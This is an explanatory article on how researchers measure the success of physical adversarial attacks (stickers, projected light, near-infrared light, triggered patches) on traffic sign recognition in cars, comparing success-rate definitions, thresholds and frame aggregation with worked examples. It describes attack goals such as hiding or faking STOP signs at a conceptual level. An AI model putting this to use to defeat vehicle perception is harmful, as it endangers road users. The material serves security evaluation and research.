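# How the success of physical attacks on traffic sign recognition is measured

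## What counts as a successful attack on traffic sign recognition?

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) software finds and identifies road signs in video from a camera behind the windscreen. The car shows the driver the detected speed limit or STOP sign, and some cars also act on it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of such cameras in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. The software relies almost entirely on deep neural networks, which learn to recognise signs from large sets of labelled photographs. These networks are known to be vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes to an image, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

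A physical adversarial attack changes a real sign or its surroundings so that the recogniser errs while people still read the scene correctly. Covering a STOP sign with a bin bag would not count. Neither recognisers nor drivers could read the sign, so the failure would reveal nothing about the software.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the number of successful trials divided by the number of counted trials. They differ in what they count as a trial, and even more in what they count as a success. Both choices depend on which stage of the car's processing they measure.

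### From camera image to driving decision

The camera delivers a stream of still frames. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) divides the work on each frame into two tasks. Detection locates the signs, usually by drawing a box around each one, and classification names the sign in the box. Some systems use a separate network for each task, while others use an object detector that does both in one run. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) calls the first design two-stage and the second single-stage. Much of the literature instead uses "two-stage" for detectors such as Faster R-CNN, in which one network proposes regions of the image and another labels them. YOLO, the most common one-stage detector, does not propose regions first.

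Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe the steps for one version, YOLO v2. The network lays a grid of 19 by 19 cells over the image and predicts five candidate boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 boxes. Every box comes with a location, a box confidence (the probability that it contains any object at all) and a probability for each of 80 object types. The software then computes

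score = box confidence × probability of the likeliest type

and discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. A final step removes boxes that largely overlap with a better one.

Suppose an unaltered STOP sign gets a box confidence of 0.8 and a STOP probability of 0.9. Their product, the score, is 0.72, which is above YOLO v2's default threshold of 0.25, so the detector reports the sign. If stickers lower the two values to 0.4 and 0.5, the score drops to 0.20 and the detector no longer reports the sign, even though STOP may still be the likeliest type. Eykholt and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, at which the detector would still report this box. The same photograph and network can therefore give a success or a failure depending on the threshold.

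Much of the early work tested classifiers without detectors. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) photographed signs, cropped the images by hand, and passed the crops to networks trained only to distinguish sign types. One of these networks chose among 17 American signs. Cropping by hand located the sign in each image, which is a detector's job. The classifier then had to assign every crop to one of its sign types, so an attacker could make it misidentify a sign but could not hide a sign from it.

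A detector receives the whole scene, in which the sign may be anywhere and of any size. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that an attacker then has to influence two predictions: whether an object exists, and what it is. A successful attack on a classifier therefore does not by itself show that a detector would fail. Some papers, such as *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020), use "traffic sign recognition" only for classifying cropped images of signs, which can obscure this difference. Detector tests are also limited, because many use networks trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs of everyday things, and the only road sign those networks can recognise is the STOP sign.

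After detection, a tracker usually links detections across frames, so that a sign missed for a moment is still tracked, typically for three seconds at most. A driver-assistance system may then light a symbol on the dashboard. In a more automated car, a planning module decides to stop and a control module applies the brakes. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the industry's scale of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3, the driver need not pay attention while the system operates within the conditions it was designed for.

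Researchers can measure an attack's success at two levels. A model-level metric, which some papers call component-level, scores only the recognition model's outputs. A system-level metric scores what the whole product does, such as which sign it displays or whether the car stops. Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attack has to cross. First, an attacker on the street controls stickers or light but not pixels, so a change that works in an image file may not work on a real sign. Second, a wrong output from the model need not change the driving, because the object may still be too far away to matter or the tracker may compensate for the error.

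### What the attacker wants, knows and uses

A hiding attack makes the recogniser miss a real sign. An appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. A targeted misclassification attack makes it report a wrong sign type that the attacker chose, while an untargeted one makes it report any wrong type. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same four goals under slightly different names, and other papers use other names.

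| Attack | Output the attacker wants | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | No report of a real sign | Disappearance attack (Eykholt and colleagues) |
| Appearing | Report of a sign that does not exist | Creation attack (Eykholt and colleagues); appearance attack (Jia and colleagues) |
| Untargeted misclassification | Any wrong sign type | Non-target attack (Jia and colleagues) |
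| Targeted misclassification | One particular wrong type | Target attack (Jia and colleagues) |

The categories in the table can overlap. If a detector labels a STOP sign as a vase, the car has no STOP sign to react to, and a researcher could count the frame as either hiding or misclassification. In their 2018 disappearance attack, Eykholt and colleagues try to push the highest STOP probability anywhere in the image below the detection threshold. A frame meets that goal whether the detector labels the sign as a vase or detects nothing.

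In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) require that human observers do not read the object in an appearing attack as a traffic sign. A pattern in which the word "STOP" remains legible does not qualify, because a recogniser that reports a STOP sign there has read the pattern much as a person would. Ma and colleagues assess whether people find the object odd separately, under stealth, so a garish pattern that nobody takes for a sign meets the first requirement but fails on stealth.

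Attack papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and parameters and can calculate how each change to the image would change the output, while a black-box attacker lacks this information. Zimmer and colleagues use an intermediate case, in which the attacker cannot look inside the classifier but can submit images and see the resulting probabilities.

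Carmakers do not publish their recognisers, so Wang and colleagues, in their study of commercial systems, treat the transfer attack as the realistic case. In this attack, the attacker designs a pattern on a public model and then uses it on a car whose model is unknown. A white-box success rate measures how well someone with inside knowledge can attack one network, so it does not show how the same pattern would affect another. Some papers also use "transfer" for moving a pattern between public models, which is much easier to test than moving it from a public model to a production car.

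Physical attacks commonly use stickers on part of a sign or posters that cover or imitate a whole one. Lovisotto and colleagues instead project visible light onto the sign. Zimmer and colleagues use near-infrared light, which many camera sensors detect but people cannot see. Pavlitska and colleagues also list shadows and a translucent patch on the camera lens.

How widely a success rate applies depends on the form of the attack. A sticker stays in place for every car that passes, day and night. An attacker can switch on a projector for one chosen vehicle, but the projected image fades in brighter daylight, so a success rate measured at dusk is a poor guide to the rate at noon. Infrared light affects only cameras without an infrared filter.

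### One altered STOP sign

Suppose someone has put stickers on a STOP sign, and a car approaches it at a steady 30 miles per hour, about 13.4 metres per second. The car's recogniser can identify an unaltered sign from 40 metres away and processes 20 frames per second, so the three-second approach yields 60 frames, one every 67 centimetres. In this invented example, "the attack worked" could mean many different things.

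At 22 metres, the confidence score for the STOP box falls below the threshold in one frame. A researcher may call this a success if the recogniser would have detected the clean sign from the same spot. The result applies to one network, one image and one threshold. Zhao and colleagues consider it too weak for a moving car, because the next frame arrives a twentieth of a second later and the recogniser may detect the sign then. They want an attack to work in most frames, if not all.

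By the end of the approach, the model has been wrong on 51 of the 60 frames, so the attack's success rate at the model level is 85%. Whether the car has missed the sign depends on how it combines frames. In their classifier paper, Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over a sample of frames, and under that rule the attack easily succeeds. But some production cars, once they have detected a sign, keep it in memory until they pass it, so the nine correct frames may be enough for the attack to fail.

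Wang and colleagues define success on commercial systems by what the dashboard shows when the driver needs the information. A hiding attack succeeds if the car does not display the STOP sign before passing it. Each approach is one trial with a yes or no result, so ten approaches of 60 frames each give ten trials, whereas counting frames would give 600.

The tester also cannot see why the car displayed a particular result. In the track tests of *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), the researchers had no access to the video that the car's recogniser used, so they recorded the drive with a separate dashboard camera. A display can also be blank for reasons other than the attack. Some cars show speed limits but do not support STOP signs, so the tester has to drive past the clean sign first. Other systems also use map data, and a car with such a system might show the right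 sign even though its camera missed it.

Success can also be measured by whether the car stops. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, count a STOP violation when the vehicle passes the stop line. In their simulated set-up, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake. Suppose the nine good frames are consecutive and suffice for a detection, and the stop line is level with the sign. If the frames fall between 31 and 25 metres from the sign, the car stops in time. If they fall between 12 and 6 metres, it brakes too late and crosses the line. In both cases, the frame score is 85% and the dashboard shows the sign before the car reaches it.

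In the second case, the attack fails by the dashboard measure but succeeds by the driving measure. The opposite can happen when the display stays blank but the car stops because the vehicle in front has stopped, so researchers cannot infer one outcome from the other. In a car that only displays signs, the driver decides whether to stop, so a test of the software alone has no driving outcome.

The claim that "the driver does not notice" is the most ambiguous. It may mean that the driver does not see the stickers, that the driver sees them but takes them for ordinary vandalism, or that the driver does not notice that the car has missed the sign. Eykholt and colleagues aimed for the second in 2017, using visible markings in the style of graffiti. All three differ from the condition in the definition, which is that people still read the sign as STOP.

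If a hiding attack on a car up to Level 2 leaves the sign legible to people, an attentive driver can still stop, so the danger depends on how much the driver has come to rely on the system. Questions about drivers' reliance and perception require measurements on people, and the recogniser's output cannot settle them. *Avara* (2024), for example, presents a platform that uses virtual reality and eye tracking to assess whether drivers perceive such attacks. People may also notice an attack's effect before its cause. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that a permanent sticker would arouse suspicion once passengers realised that their cars had driven past an altered sign without stopping.

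## How is success scored in a single camera frame?

The smallest unit researchers score is a single camera frame. They compare the recogniser's output for each frame with the output the attacker wanted, then report the share of frames in which the attack worked. Papers differ in which frames they count as successes and which they include in the total, so two papers could report very different rates for the same recording.

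*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives the plainest definition of the success rate for classifiers, as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. This rate is easy to compute because it requires no pictures of the clean sign, but it also counts errors that the attack did not cause. If a sign is too far away for the recogniser to classify correctly even without stickers, every frame from that distance counts as a success for an untargeted attack.

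### Comparing each frame with a clean one

Eykholt and colleagues, in their classifier paper, avoid this problem by photographing the sign twice from each position, once clean and once altered. Let c be the clean image, A(c) the altered one from the same distance and angle, f the classifier, y the true sign type and y* the type the attacker chose. Their rate is

success rate = (pairs with f(c) = y and f(A(c)) = y*) ÷ (pairs with f(c) = y)

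If the classifier misreads the clean sign, the pair drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. The rate therefore measures how often the attack turns a correct reading into the one the attacker wanted.

For an untargeted attack, any reading other than the correct label y counts as a success. This rule can give a much higher score than the targeted rule. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped their photographs loosely instead of by hand, one sticker design tested on one classifier scored 60% under the targeted rule and 100% under the untargeted rule.

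*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* uses the untargeted version under the name physical adversarial success rate (PASR). The researchers displayed clean and altered versions of signs on a television screen and photographed them from a range of positions. They counted only the angles at which the classifier read the clean sign correctly, because at some extreme angles it failed on clean signs too. One sign, photographed from 28 angles, scored 0.96. That could mean 27 successes at 28 counted angles or 24 at 25, so a rate should always be reported with the number of angles counted.

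The same ratio is common outside road signs. *SAIPAS* (2025), which deals with target recognition in radar images, calls it the fooling rate.

Pairing frames of the clean and altered signs is simple when the camera stands still but harder on the road, because nobody can film a sign with and without its stickers at the same moment. Eykholt and colleagues drove past the two signs separately, so their frames matched only approximately. This did not affect their result for the American-sign classifier, because it read the clean sign correctly in every frame they sampled.

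A clean baseline cannot show whether a sticker's optimised pattern caused the failure, because any sticker of the same size might have confused the recogniser. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of vehicles seen from above, therefore uses an unoptimised design of the same size on the same vehicles as a control. It calculates net success by subtracting the control's success rate from the attack's. If an optimised sticker defeats the recogniser in 85% of counted frames and an unoptimised one does so in 15%, the optimisation accounts for 70 percentage points. The study counts only vehicles that the recogniser found in the clean image, since an attack cannot hide a vehicle that the recogniser had already missed. If the recogniser found none, the study reports the rate as undefined rather than zero.

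### Counting only frames with a detection

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, use a different denominator for their drive-by tests. Their software looks for circular shapes in the frame, crops them and passes them to a classifier. If the classifier's confidence is too low, the software discards the result as a false detection. Their rate is

drive-by success = (frames in which the software detects a sign and reads it as the target) ÷ (frames in which it detects a sign)

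This formula has no clean-sign condition. Some of their attacks start from a company logo or a blank disc, which has no correct sign type, so Eykholt and colleagues' condition could not apply to them.

The denominator leaves out every frame in which the software missed the object. For an altered speed-limit sign, this omits a failure that could matter as much as a misreading, since the car has no limit to display. For a logo that is supposed to pass as a sign, the omission inflates the attack's score, because ignoring a logo is the correct behaviour. If the software detected a logo in only one frame out of 100 and read it as the target in that frame, the attack would score 100%.

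### Four rules for four goals

Jia and colleagues attack a detector and judge success by a separate rule for each of the attacker's goals. They use a detection score threshold of 0.25.

| Goal | A frame is a success if | Frames that count |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The clean sign scores above 0.25 and the altered sign scores below it | All |
| Appearing | The detector reads the object as the chosen sign | All |
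| Untargeted misclassification | The detector reads the clean sign correctly but does not report the true type for the altered one | Those with a correct clean reading |
| Targeted misclassification | The detector reads the clean sign correctly and the altered one as the chosen type | Those with a correct clean reading |

Counting all frames makes sense for an appearing attack, which has no clean sign to compare with. For a hiding attack, it lowers the maximum score, because a frame in which the detector misses the clean sign counts as a trial but can never be a success. If the detector finds the clean sign in 80% of frames, a perfect hiding attack scores 80%. Jia and colleagues found that detection of their clean signs dropped sharply beyond 25 metres, so the maximum is lowest there. Their misclassification rates aren't limited in this way, so comparing them directly with the hiding rates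 is unsafe.

The hiding rule is strict in another way, because a frame does not count as hidden if the detector reports the altered sign as another type with a score above 0.25. The untargeted rule is looser, since a detector that reports nothing has also failed to report the true type. Whether such a frame counts as a misclassification depends on how the researcher reads the rule.

### One hundred frames under every rule

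An invented example shows how much these definitions differ. A researcher has 100 pairs of frames of a STOP sign, and each pair has one clean and one altered image taken from the same position. The attacker wants the recogniser to read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The results at a threshold of 0.25 are as follows.

| Output for the altered sign | Recogniser reads the clean sign as STOP (80 pairs) | Recogniser misses the clean sign (20 pairs) |
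|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 45 | 42 | 0 |
| Another wrong sign | 6 | 0 |
| No sign | 20 | 20 |
| STOP | 12 | 0 |

The 20 pairs on the right come from far away, where the recogniser finds neither version of the sign. Each definition gives the following rates for these pairs. The last row uses the disappearance rate, a detector metric that Guo and colleagues define as the share of objects the detector misses completely after the attack.

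| Definition | Successes | Counted frames | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain targeted rate (Guo and colleagues) | 42 | 100 | 42% |
| Targeted rate with a clean baseline (Eykholt and colleagues; Jia and colleagues) | 42 | 80 | 52.5% |
| Drive-by success (Sitawarin and colleagues) | 42 | 60 | 70% |
| PASR or Jia's untargeted rate, if only a wrong sign type counts | 48 | 80 | 60% |
| PASR or Jia's untargeted rate, if a missed sign also counts | 68 | 80 | 85% |
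| Hiding rate (Jia and colleagues) | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Disappearance rate (Guo and colleagues) | 40 | 100 | 40% |

The top three rows share a numerator of 42, so the rate ranges from 42% to 70% only because the denominators differ. The drive-by rate is the highest because it excludes the 40 frames in which the recogniser found nothing. In 20 of those frames, the recogniser could find the sign when it was unaltered, so the alteration prevented detection, which was not the effect the attacker wanted.

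When researchers apply a classifier's formula to a detector, they have to decide how to count missed signs. In the two untargeted rows, that decision changes the result by 25 percentage points. Eykholt and colleagues and the PASR tests did not face it because they used classifiers, which cannot miss a sign.

The disappearance rate is double the hiding rate because it includes the 20 distant frames in which the recogniser also missed the clean sign.

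All of these rates are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. The 52.5% rate measures how often the attacker gets the chosen misreading when the recogniser could otherwise read the sign. The recogniser reports STOP in only 12 of the 100 altered frames, so 88% measures how often it fails to report the STOP sign on this stretch of road, for any reason. With the clean sign, it would have failed in 20% of frames.

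### Changing the confidence threshold

All of these rates also depend on the detection threshold. Suppose the researcher raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 and reprocesses the same 100 pairs. The recogniser now reads the clean sign in only 70 of them. In those 70 pairs, it reads the altered sign as a speed limit of 45 in 28, as another wrong sign in 4 and as STOP in 3, and it reports nothing in 35. In the other 30 pairs, it misses both versions.

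Jia's hiding rate rises from 20% to 35%, because weak detections of the altered sign disappear. The targeted rate with a clean baseline falls from 52.5% to 40%, because many of the speed-limit readings were weak too. Drive-by success rises from 70% to 80%, because the recogniser now detects the altered sign in only 35 frames and reads it as the target in 28 of them. The attack therefore looks stronger by two measures and weaker by the third, although the stickers and photographs are unchanged.

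Experiments on other objects show the same sensitivity to the detector's threshold. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) adds digital noise to photographs of everyday objects. At one stage of the attack, a detector with a threshold of 0.50 found nothing in an image, while at 0.25 it still found objects, though inaccurately. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested six detectors on images of people, and attack success rose with the threshold for all six. It rose from 67.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7 for YOLO11s, and from 3.6% at 0.1 to 77.4% at 0.4 for GDINO-Base, which searches for objects described in words.

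The paper suggests that tasks which require more precision are more vulnerable, but part of the rise is arithmetic. A higher threshold can only remove detections, and when an attack aims to suppress them, each removal from an altered image helps the attacker. Removals from clean images shrink the denominator of a rate with a clean baseline and lower the maximum possible value of Jia's hiding rate. If the threshold were so high that the recogniser never detected the clean sign, Jia's hiding rate would be 0%, while the rate with a clean baseline would be undefined because its denominator would be zero.

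If a classifier has no threshold, its most likely label counts however low its confidence. In one photograph of an altered right-turn sign, the classifier of Eykholt and colleagues chose STOP, the attacker's target, with a confidence of only 0.13. The photograph counted as a success, although the next label, Yield, also had a confidence of 0.13 after rounding. Sitawarin and colleagues note that a recogniser could set its threshold close to 1 to reject doubtful detections. With that threshold, this photograph would not count as a success.

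Carmakers do not publish their thresholds, so a success rate measured at one threshold is hard to apply to a production car. It is more useful to report success rates at several thresholds, alongside the results for clean signs.

### Average precision and average confidence

Some papers report mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object detectors. To compute it, researchers sort a detector's boxes for one sign type by confidence. Moving down the list, they track precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real signs found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all sign types. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right type and overlaps the true box enough, which often means that the shared area is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

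Guo and colleagues list the drop in mAP between clean and attacked images as one measure of an attack on a detector. It measures the decline in the detector's overall performance, but not how often the detector fails on one altered sign. Jia and colleagues' detector distinguished 50 sign types. If an attack on such a detector reduced the average precision for one type from 0.80 to zero and left the others unchanged, mAP would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, even though the attack succeeded completely.

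mAP also combines results over the whole range of confidence values, whereas a car runs at one setting. It can fall because the boxes are badly placed, even when every label is right. And it treats all wrong labels alike, so it cannot show whether the detector gave the particular label the attacker wanted.

A detector's mAP on clean images does not predict how well it resists an attack. Jia and colleagues designed attack patterns on YOLO v5 and tested them on other detectors. Faster R-CNN and CenterNet had almost the same mAP on clean images (72.6% and 72.0%), but the targeted attack succeeded in 58.62% of counted frames on Faster R-CNN and in none on CenterNet. Jia and colleagues attribute the attack's failure on CenterNet to that detector's low accuracy on small objects. That explanation seems incomplete, because Faster R-CNN's mAP for small objects was only about six points higher (61.5%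 against 55.3%).

Average confidence loss measures how far the attack lowers the recogniser's score, whether or not the output changes. Suppose the score for a STOP sign falls from 0.90 to 0.30 in every frame. The average loss is 0.60, but at a threshold of 0.25 the recogniser still reports the sign, so the hiding rate is zero. If the score instead falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the average loss is only 0.10, but the hiding rate is 100%.

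Averages over selected frames can mislead. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places stickers along the edges of traffic signs, reports the loss of confidence for samples on which the attack failed. This helps identify near misses but leaves out the successes. Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the confidence in the target type over successful examples only. In one of their digital tests, on a classifier trained to resist attacks, that average was 0.9957, but the success rate was just 6.67%. The confidence figure alone would make the attack seem very strong.

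### Attacks that must also leave the sign working

For most attacks, the clean sign serves only as a baseline. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, make normal behaviour part of the attacker's goal. Their patch stays on the sign permanently but should have no effect until the attacker triggers it, for example by shining coloured light on it or placing a traffic cone nearby. The attacker can then choose when to strike, and other cars pass without incident. The rate is

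success rate = (samples with the wanted wrong output when triggered and normal output when not triggered) ÷ (all samples)

This differs from the clean-sign condition of Eykholt and colleagues in two ways. First, the comparison image shows the patched sign without the trigger, so it tests the patch as well as the recogniser. Second, if the untriggered output is wrong, the sample stays in the denominator and counts as a failed attack. This is reasonable because the attacker wants the patch to disrupt the recogniser only when triggered.

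In one digital test with YOLO v5, the detector missed the object in 90.5% of samples with the trigger and behaved normally in 91.3% without it. Both conditions held in 87.9% of samples. Given only the first two rates, the joint rate could be anywhere from 81.8% to 90.5%, so researchers have to check both conditions on each sample to find it.

Jiang and colleagues also designed patches that can cause two different wrong outputs, each triggered by its own colour of light. They report benign accuracy (how often the recogniser reads the patched sign correctly without the light), a success rate for each wrong output, and a joint rate for how often all three results are achieved together. On the ResNet-50 classifier, benign accuracy was 74.9%, the success rates for the two wrong outputs were 87.3% and 99.7%, and the joint rate was 65.4%.

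The definition of each goal rate also requires normal behaviour without the light. If all the figures referred to the same images, no goal rate could exceed 74.9%. Either the goal rates include only images that the classifier read correctly without the light, or the requirement was not applied. The 99.7% therefore cannot be the share of all patched signs on which that attack would work as intended.

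## How are frame results combined over distance or a whole drive?

A car that drives towards an altered sign records dozens of frames, and its recogniser may be wrong in some and right in others. To judge the whole drive, researchers can average the frame results over the recording or over stretches of road, sample only some frames, take a vote, or look for a period in which the attack kept working. The same drive can make an attack look strong under one rule and unsuccessful under another.

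An invented drive illustrates the differences. As in the earlier example, a car approaches an altered STOP sign at a steady 30 miles per hour, and its recogniser processes 20 frames per second. The car covers the last 30 metres in 2.24 seconds, which gives about 45 frames. The attacker wants to hide the sign. The recogniser would detect an unaltered sign in all 45 frames. Its results for the altered sign are as follows.

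| Frames | Distance from the sign | Recogniser's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 30.0 to 17.9 m | Missed |
| 20 | 17.3 m | Detected |
| 21–24 | 16.6 to 14.6 m | Missed |
| 25 | 13.9 m | Detected |
| 26–29 | 13.2 to 11.2 m | Missed |
| 30 | 10.6 m | Detected |
| 31–33 | 9.9 to 8.5 m | Missed |
| 34–45 | 7.9 to 0.5 m | Detected |

### Averaging over all frames or by distance

The simplest rule is to divide the number of frames in which the attack worked by the total number in the video. Zhao and colleagues use it for most of their results. In the invented drive, the recogniser misses the sign in 30 of 45 frames, so the attack scores 66.7%.

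This average ignores the order of the frames, so it would be the same if all 15 detections had come at the start of the drive, when the car still had time to stop. The average also depends on where the recording starts. If the recording had started 10 metres earlier and the recogniser had missed the sign in all 15 extra frames, the score would rise to 75%, even though the last 30 metres would be unchanged. Starting points vary widely between papers. Zhao and colleagues start their road tests 25 metres from the sign, Zimmer and colleagues at 30 metres, and Eykholt and colleagues at about 76 metres.

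Averaging by distance bin keeps some of the order of the frames, because the researcher divides the approach into stretches and calculates a separate rate for each. With 10-metre bins, the invented attack has a success rate of 100% between 30 and 20 metres, 80% between 20 and 10 metres, and 20% over the last 10 metres.

Zhao and colleagues filmed altered STOP signs in 5-metre stretches at four viewing angles. Averaged over the angles, their hiding attack succeeded in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 metres but in 70% between 10 and 15 metres. They attribute the lower rate at close range to the detector, which finds nearby signs more easily. Their appearing attack generally weakened with distance, because the camera captures less of the printed pattern from far away. On a cloudy day, it succeeded in over 98% of frames at every angle between 5 and 10 metres.

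These trends matter because some stretches of road are more important than others. Zhao and colleagues note that a car which first detects a STOP sign 10 metres away may be unable to stop in time. A hiding attack that fails only in the last few metres could therefore still keep the car from stopping in time. Distance bins would show where the attack failed, which a single average would hide.

Narrower bins show more precisely where failures occur but contain fewer frames. At 30 miles per hour and 20 frames per second, a 5-metre bin holds about seven frames from each drive, so one frame changes the bin's rate for that drive by 14 percentage points.

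### Sampling and voting

Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to classify only every k-th frame, because classifying every frame would take too much computing power, and then to take a majority vote of the results. In their drive-by tests, they set k to 10. They also tried 15 and saw no significant change in the success rate.

The starting frame can matter as much as k. In the invented drive, a recogniser that processes frames 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 misses the sign in four of them, so the attack scores 80%. If it processes frames 10, 20, 30 and 40 instead, it misses the sign only in frame 10, and the attack scores 25%. The example exaggerates the effect because the isolated detections fall exactly five frames apart, but any short drive leaves few sampled frames. A researcher can reduce the problem by averaging over all ten possible starting frames, which here means using every frame.

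A majority vote turns the rate into a yes or no result. Over all 45 frames, the attack succeeds because misses outnumber detections 30 to 15. It also succeeds in the sample that starts at frame 1, by four votes to one, but fails in the sample that starts at frame 10, by three votes to one. The vote also discards the margin, so an attack that works in 51% of frames gets the same result as one that works in all of them.

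A car must decide before it passes the sign, so a realistic vote can cover only the most recent frames. Suppose the car reports the sign once the recogniser has detected it in at least five of the last nine frames. In the invented drive, that first happens at frame 37, about 6 metres from the sign. The attack succeeds under a vote over the whole approach, but under this rule the car does report the sign, too late to stop at this speed.

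### Success over consecutive frames

Zhao and colleagues propose a measure for videos that last much longer than a car needs to make a decision. They calculate the share of successful frames in every block of 100 consecutive frames (3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second). The blocks overlap, so a video of 900 frames contains 801 of them. They report the highest share in any block recorded more than 10 metres from the sign.

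Despite its name, the measure does not require an unbroken run of successes. The invented drive is too short for a 100-frame block, but its best block of 20 frames, or one second, contains 19 misses and one detection, so the attack scores 95%. The attack would fail under a rule that required the recogniser to miss the sign for a full second without interruption, because the longest unbroken run is 19 frames, one too few.

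Reporting the best block makes sense for an appearing attack, because a car may brake after detecting a false STOP sign for only a short time. The worst block is more informative for a hiding attack, because the car needs only one period of reliable detection and the attacker has to prevent every such period. In the invented drive, the attack succeeds in 35% of frames in its worst 20-frame block.

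The two figures can also differ widely in real videos. Zhao and colleagues tested four sticker styles outdoors on the YOLO v3 detector. For three styles, the average over the whole video was above 50%, while the best block was above 93%.

A fixed number of frames also covers a different distance at each speed. Zhao and colleagues' videos averaged about 900 frames for an approach from 25 metres to 1 metre, which is slower than walking pace. At that pace, 100 frames cover about 2.7 metres. A car at 30 kilometres per hour crosses that distance in a third of a second, so a high score for the best 100-frame block doesn't show that the attack would work for 3.3 seconds of driving. The camera would record about 90 frames over the car's full 25-metre approach, too few to fill one block.

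The table gives the result of each rule for the invented drive.

| Rule | Frames | Result for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all frames | 30 of 45 | 66.7% |
| Bin from 30 to 20 m | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Bin from 20 to 10 m | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Bin from 10 to 0 m | 3 of 15 | 20% |
| Every tenth frame, from frame 1 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Every tenth frame, from frame 10 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Majority vote over all frames | 30 of 45 | Success |
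| Vote over the latest nine frames | 4 of 9 at frame 37 | Failure, at about 6 m |
| Best block of 20 frames | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Worst block of 20 frames | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Unbroken run of 20 frames | Longest run 19 | Failure |

### Why braking changes the average

At a steady speed, every bin of equal length contains the same number of frames, so the average over all frames equals the average of the bins. This stops being true when the car slows down, because the camera takes frames at regular time intervals and so records more frames per metre of road.

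Suppose the driver brakes evenly from 30 metres away and stops level with the sign, and the attack works as often in each bin as before. The approach takes 4.5 seconds instead of 2.24, and most of the extra frames come from the last 10 metres.

| Distance | Attack's success rate | Frames at a steady speed | Frames when braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 20 m | 100% | 15 | 16 |
| 20 to 10 m | 80% | 15 | 21 |
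| 10 to 0 m | 20% | 15 | 52 |

The average of the three bins is still 66.7%, but the average over all frames falls to about 49%, and the attack now loses a majority vote. If the car waits at the line for five seconds with the sign in view, it records another 100 frames at close range, and the average over all frames drops to about a third. The stickers and the recogniser are the same throughout. For an appearing attack that works best at close range, braking would raise the score.

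The bin average measures how well the attack works along the road, and the frame average how well it works over the time the car spends there. Both are valid, but two frame averages are comparable only if the cars drove at similar speeds. Eykholt and colleagues report speeds between 0 and 20 miles per hour, so their drive-by rate may give extra weight to where the car was slowest.

### The dispute over the first altered STOP signs

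These choices played a part in an early dispute, although the two sides also tested different kinds of software. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) recall earlier attempts to fool a detector with altered STOP signs. When they filmed the signs outdoors, the patterns barely affected the detector's performance. They suspected that changes in scale and angle during an approach disrupted the patterns.

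Eykholt and colleagues wanted to produce patterns that would survive those changes. The field had no standard test, so they proposed one with two stages. In the lab stage, they photographed both the clean and the altered sign from each of 15 fixed combinations of distance and angle, ranging from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and from 0 to 60 degrees. In the field stage, they drove along a straight track towards each sign, recording with a smartphone mounted in the car until they had passed it. They argued that an attack that scored highly in both stages would probably work under the conditions that cars commonly meet.

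Their best-known attack used black and white stickers on a real STOP sign. The classifier for American signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of lab images and 84.8% of the sampled drive-by frames. A poster covering the whole sign succeeded in every lab image and every sampled frame. Similar stickers designed for a classifier trained mainly on German signs succeeded in 80% of lab images and 87.5% of sampled frames.

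The attack did better from a moving car than in the lab, probably because the two stages weighted viewing angles differently. All three lab failures came from oblique angles of 15 or 45 degrees, while all seven head-on images succeeded. On a straight track, the view from the car is almost head-on for most of the approach. The lab average therefore depends heavily on which positions the researchers chose. Two thirds of those positions were within 15 feet (4.6 metres) of the sign, where a moving car has little time left to react.

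Lu and colleagues responded by running two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of Eykholt and colleagues. Both detectors found the altered STOP sign in every photograph. They also detected altered signs about as well as real ones in the low-resolution videos, and again in the full-resolution files that Eykholt and colleagues supplied. Both had more trouble with small, distant signs, and YOLO lost them sooner. Lu and colleagues considered the effects so strong that a significance test would be pointless. They gave no frame percentages, so readers cannot compare their result directly with the 84.8%.

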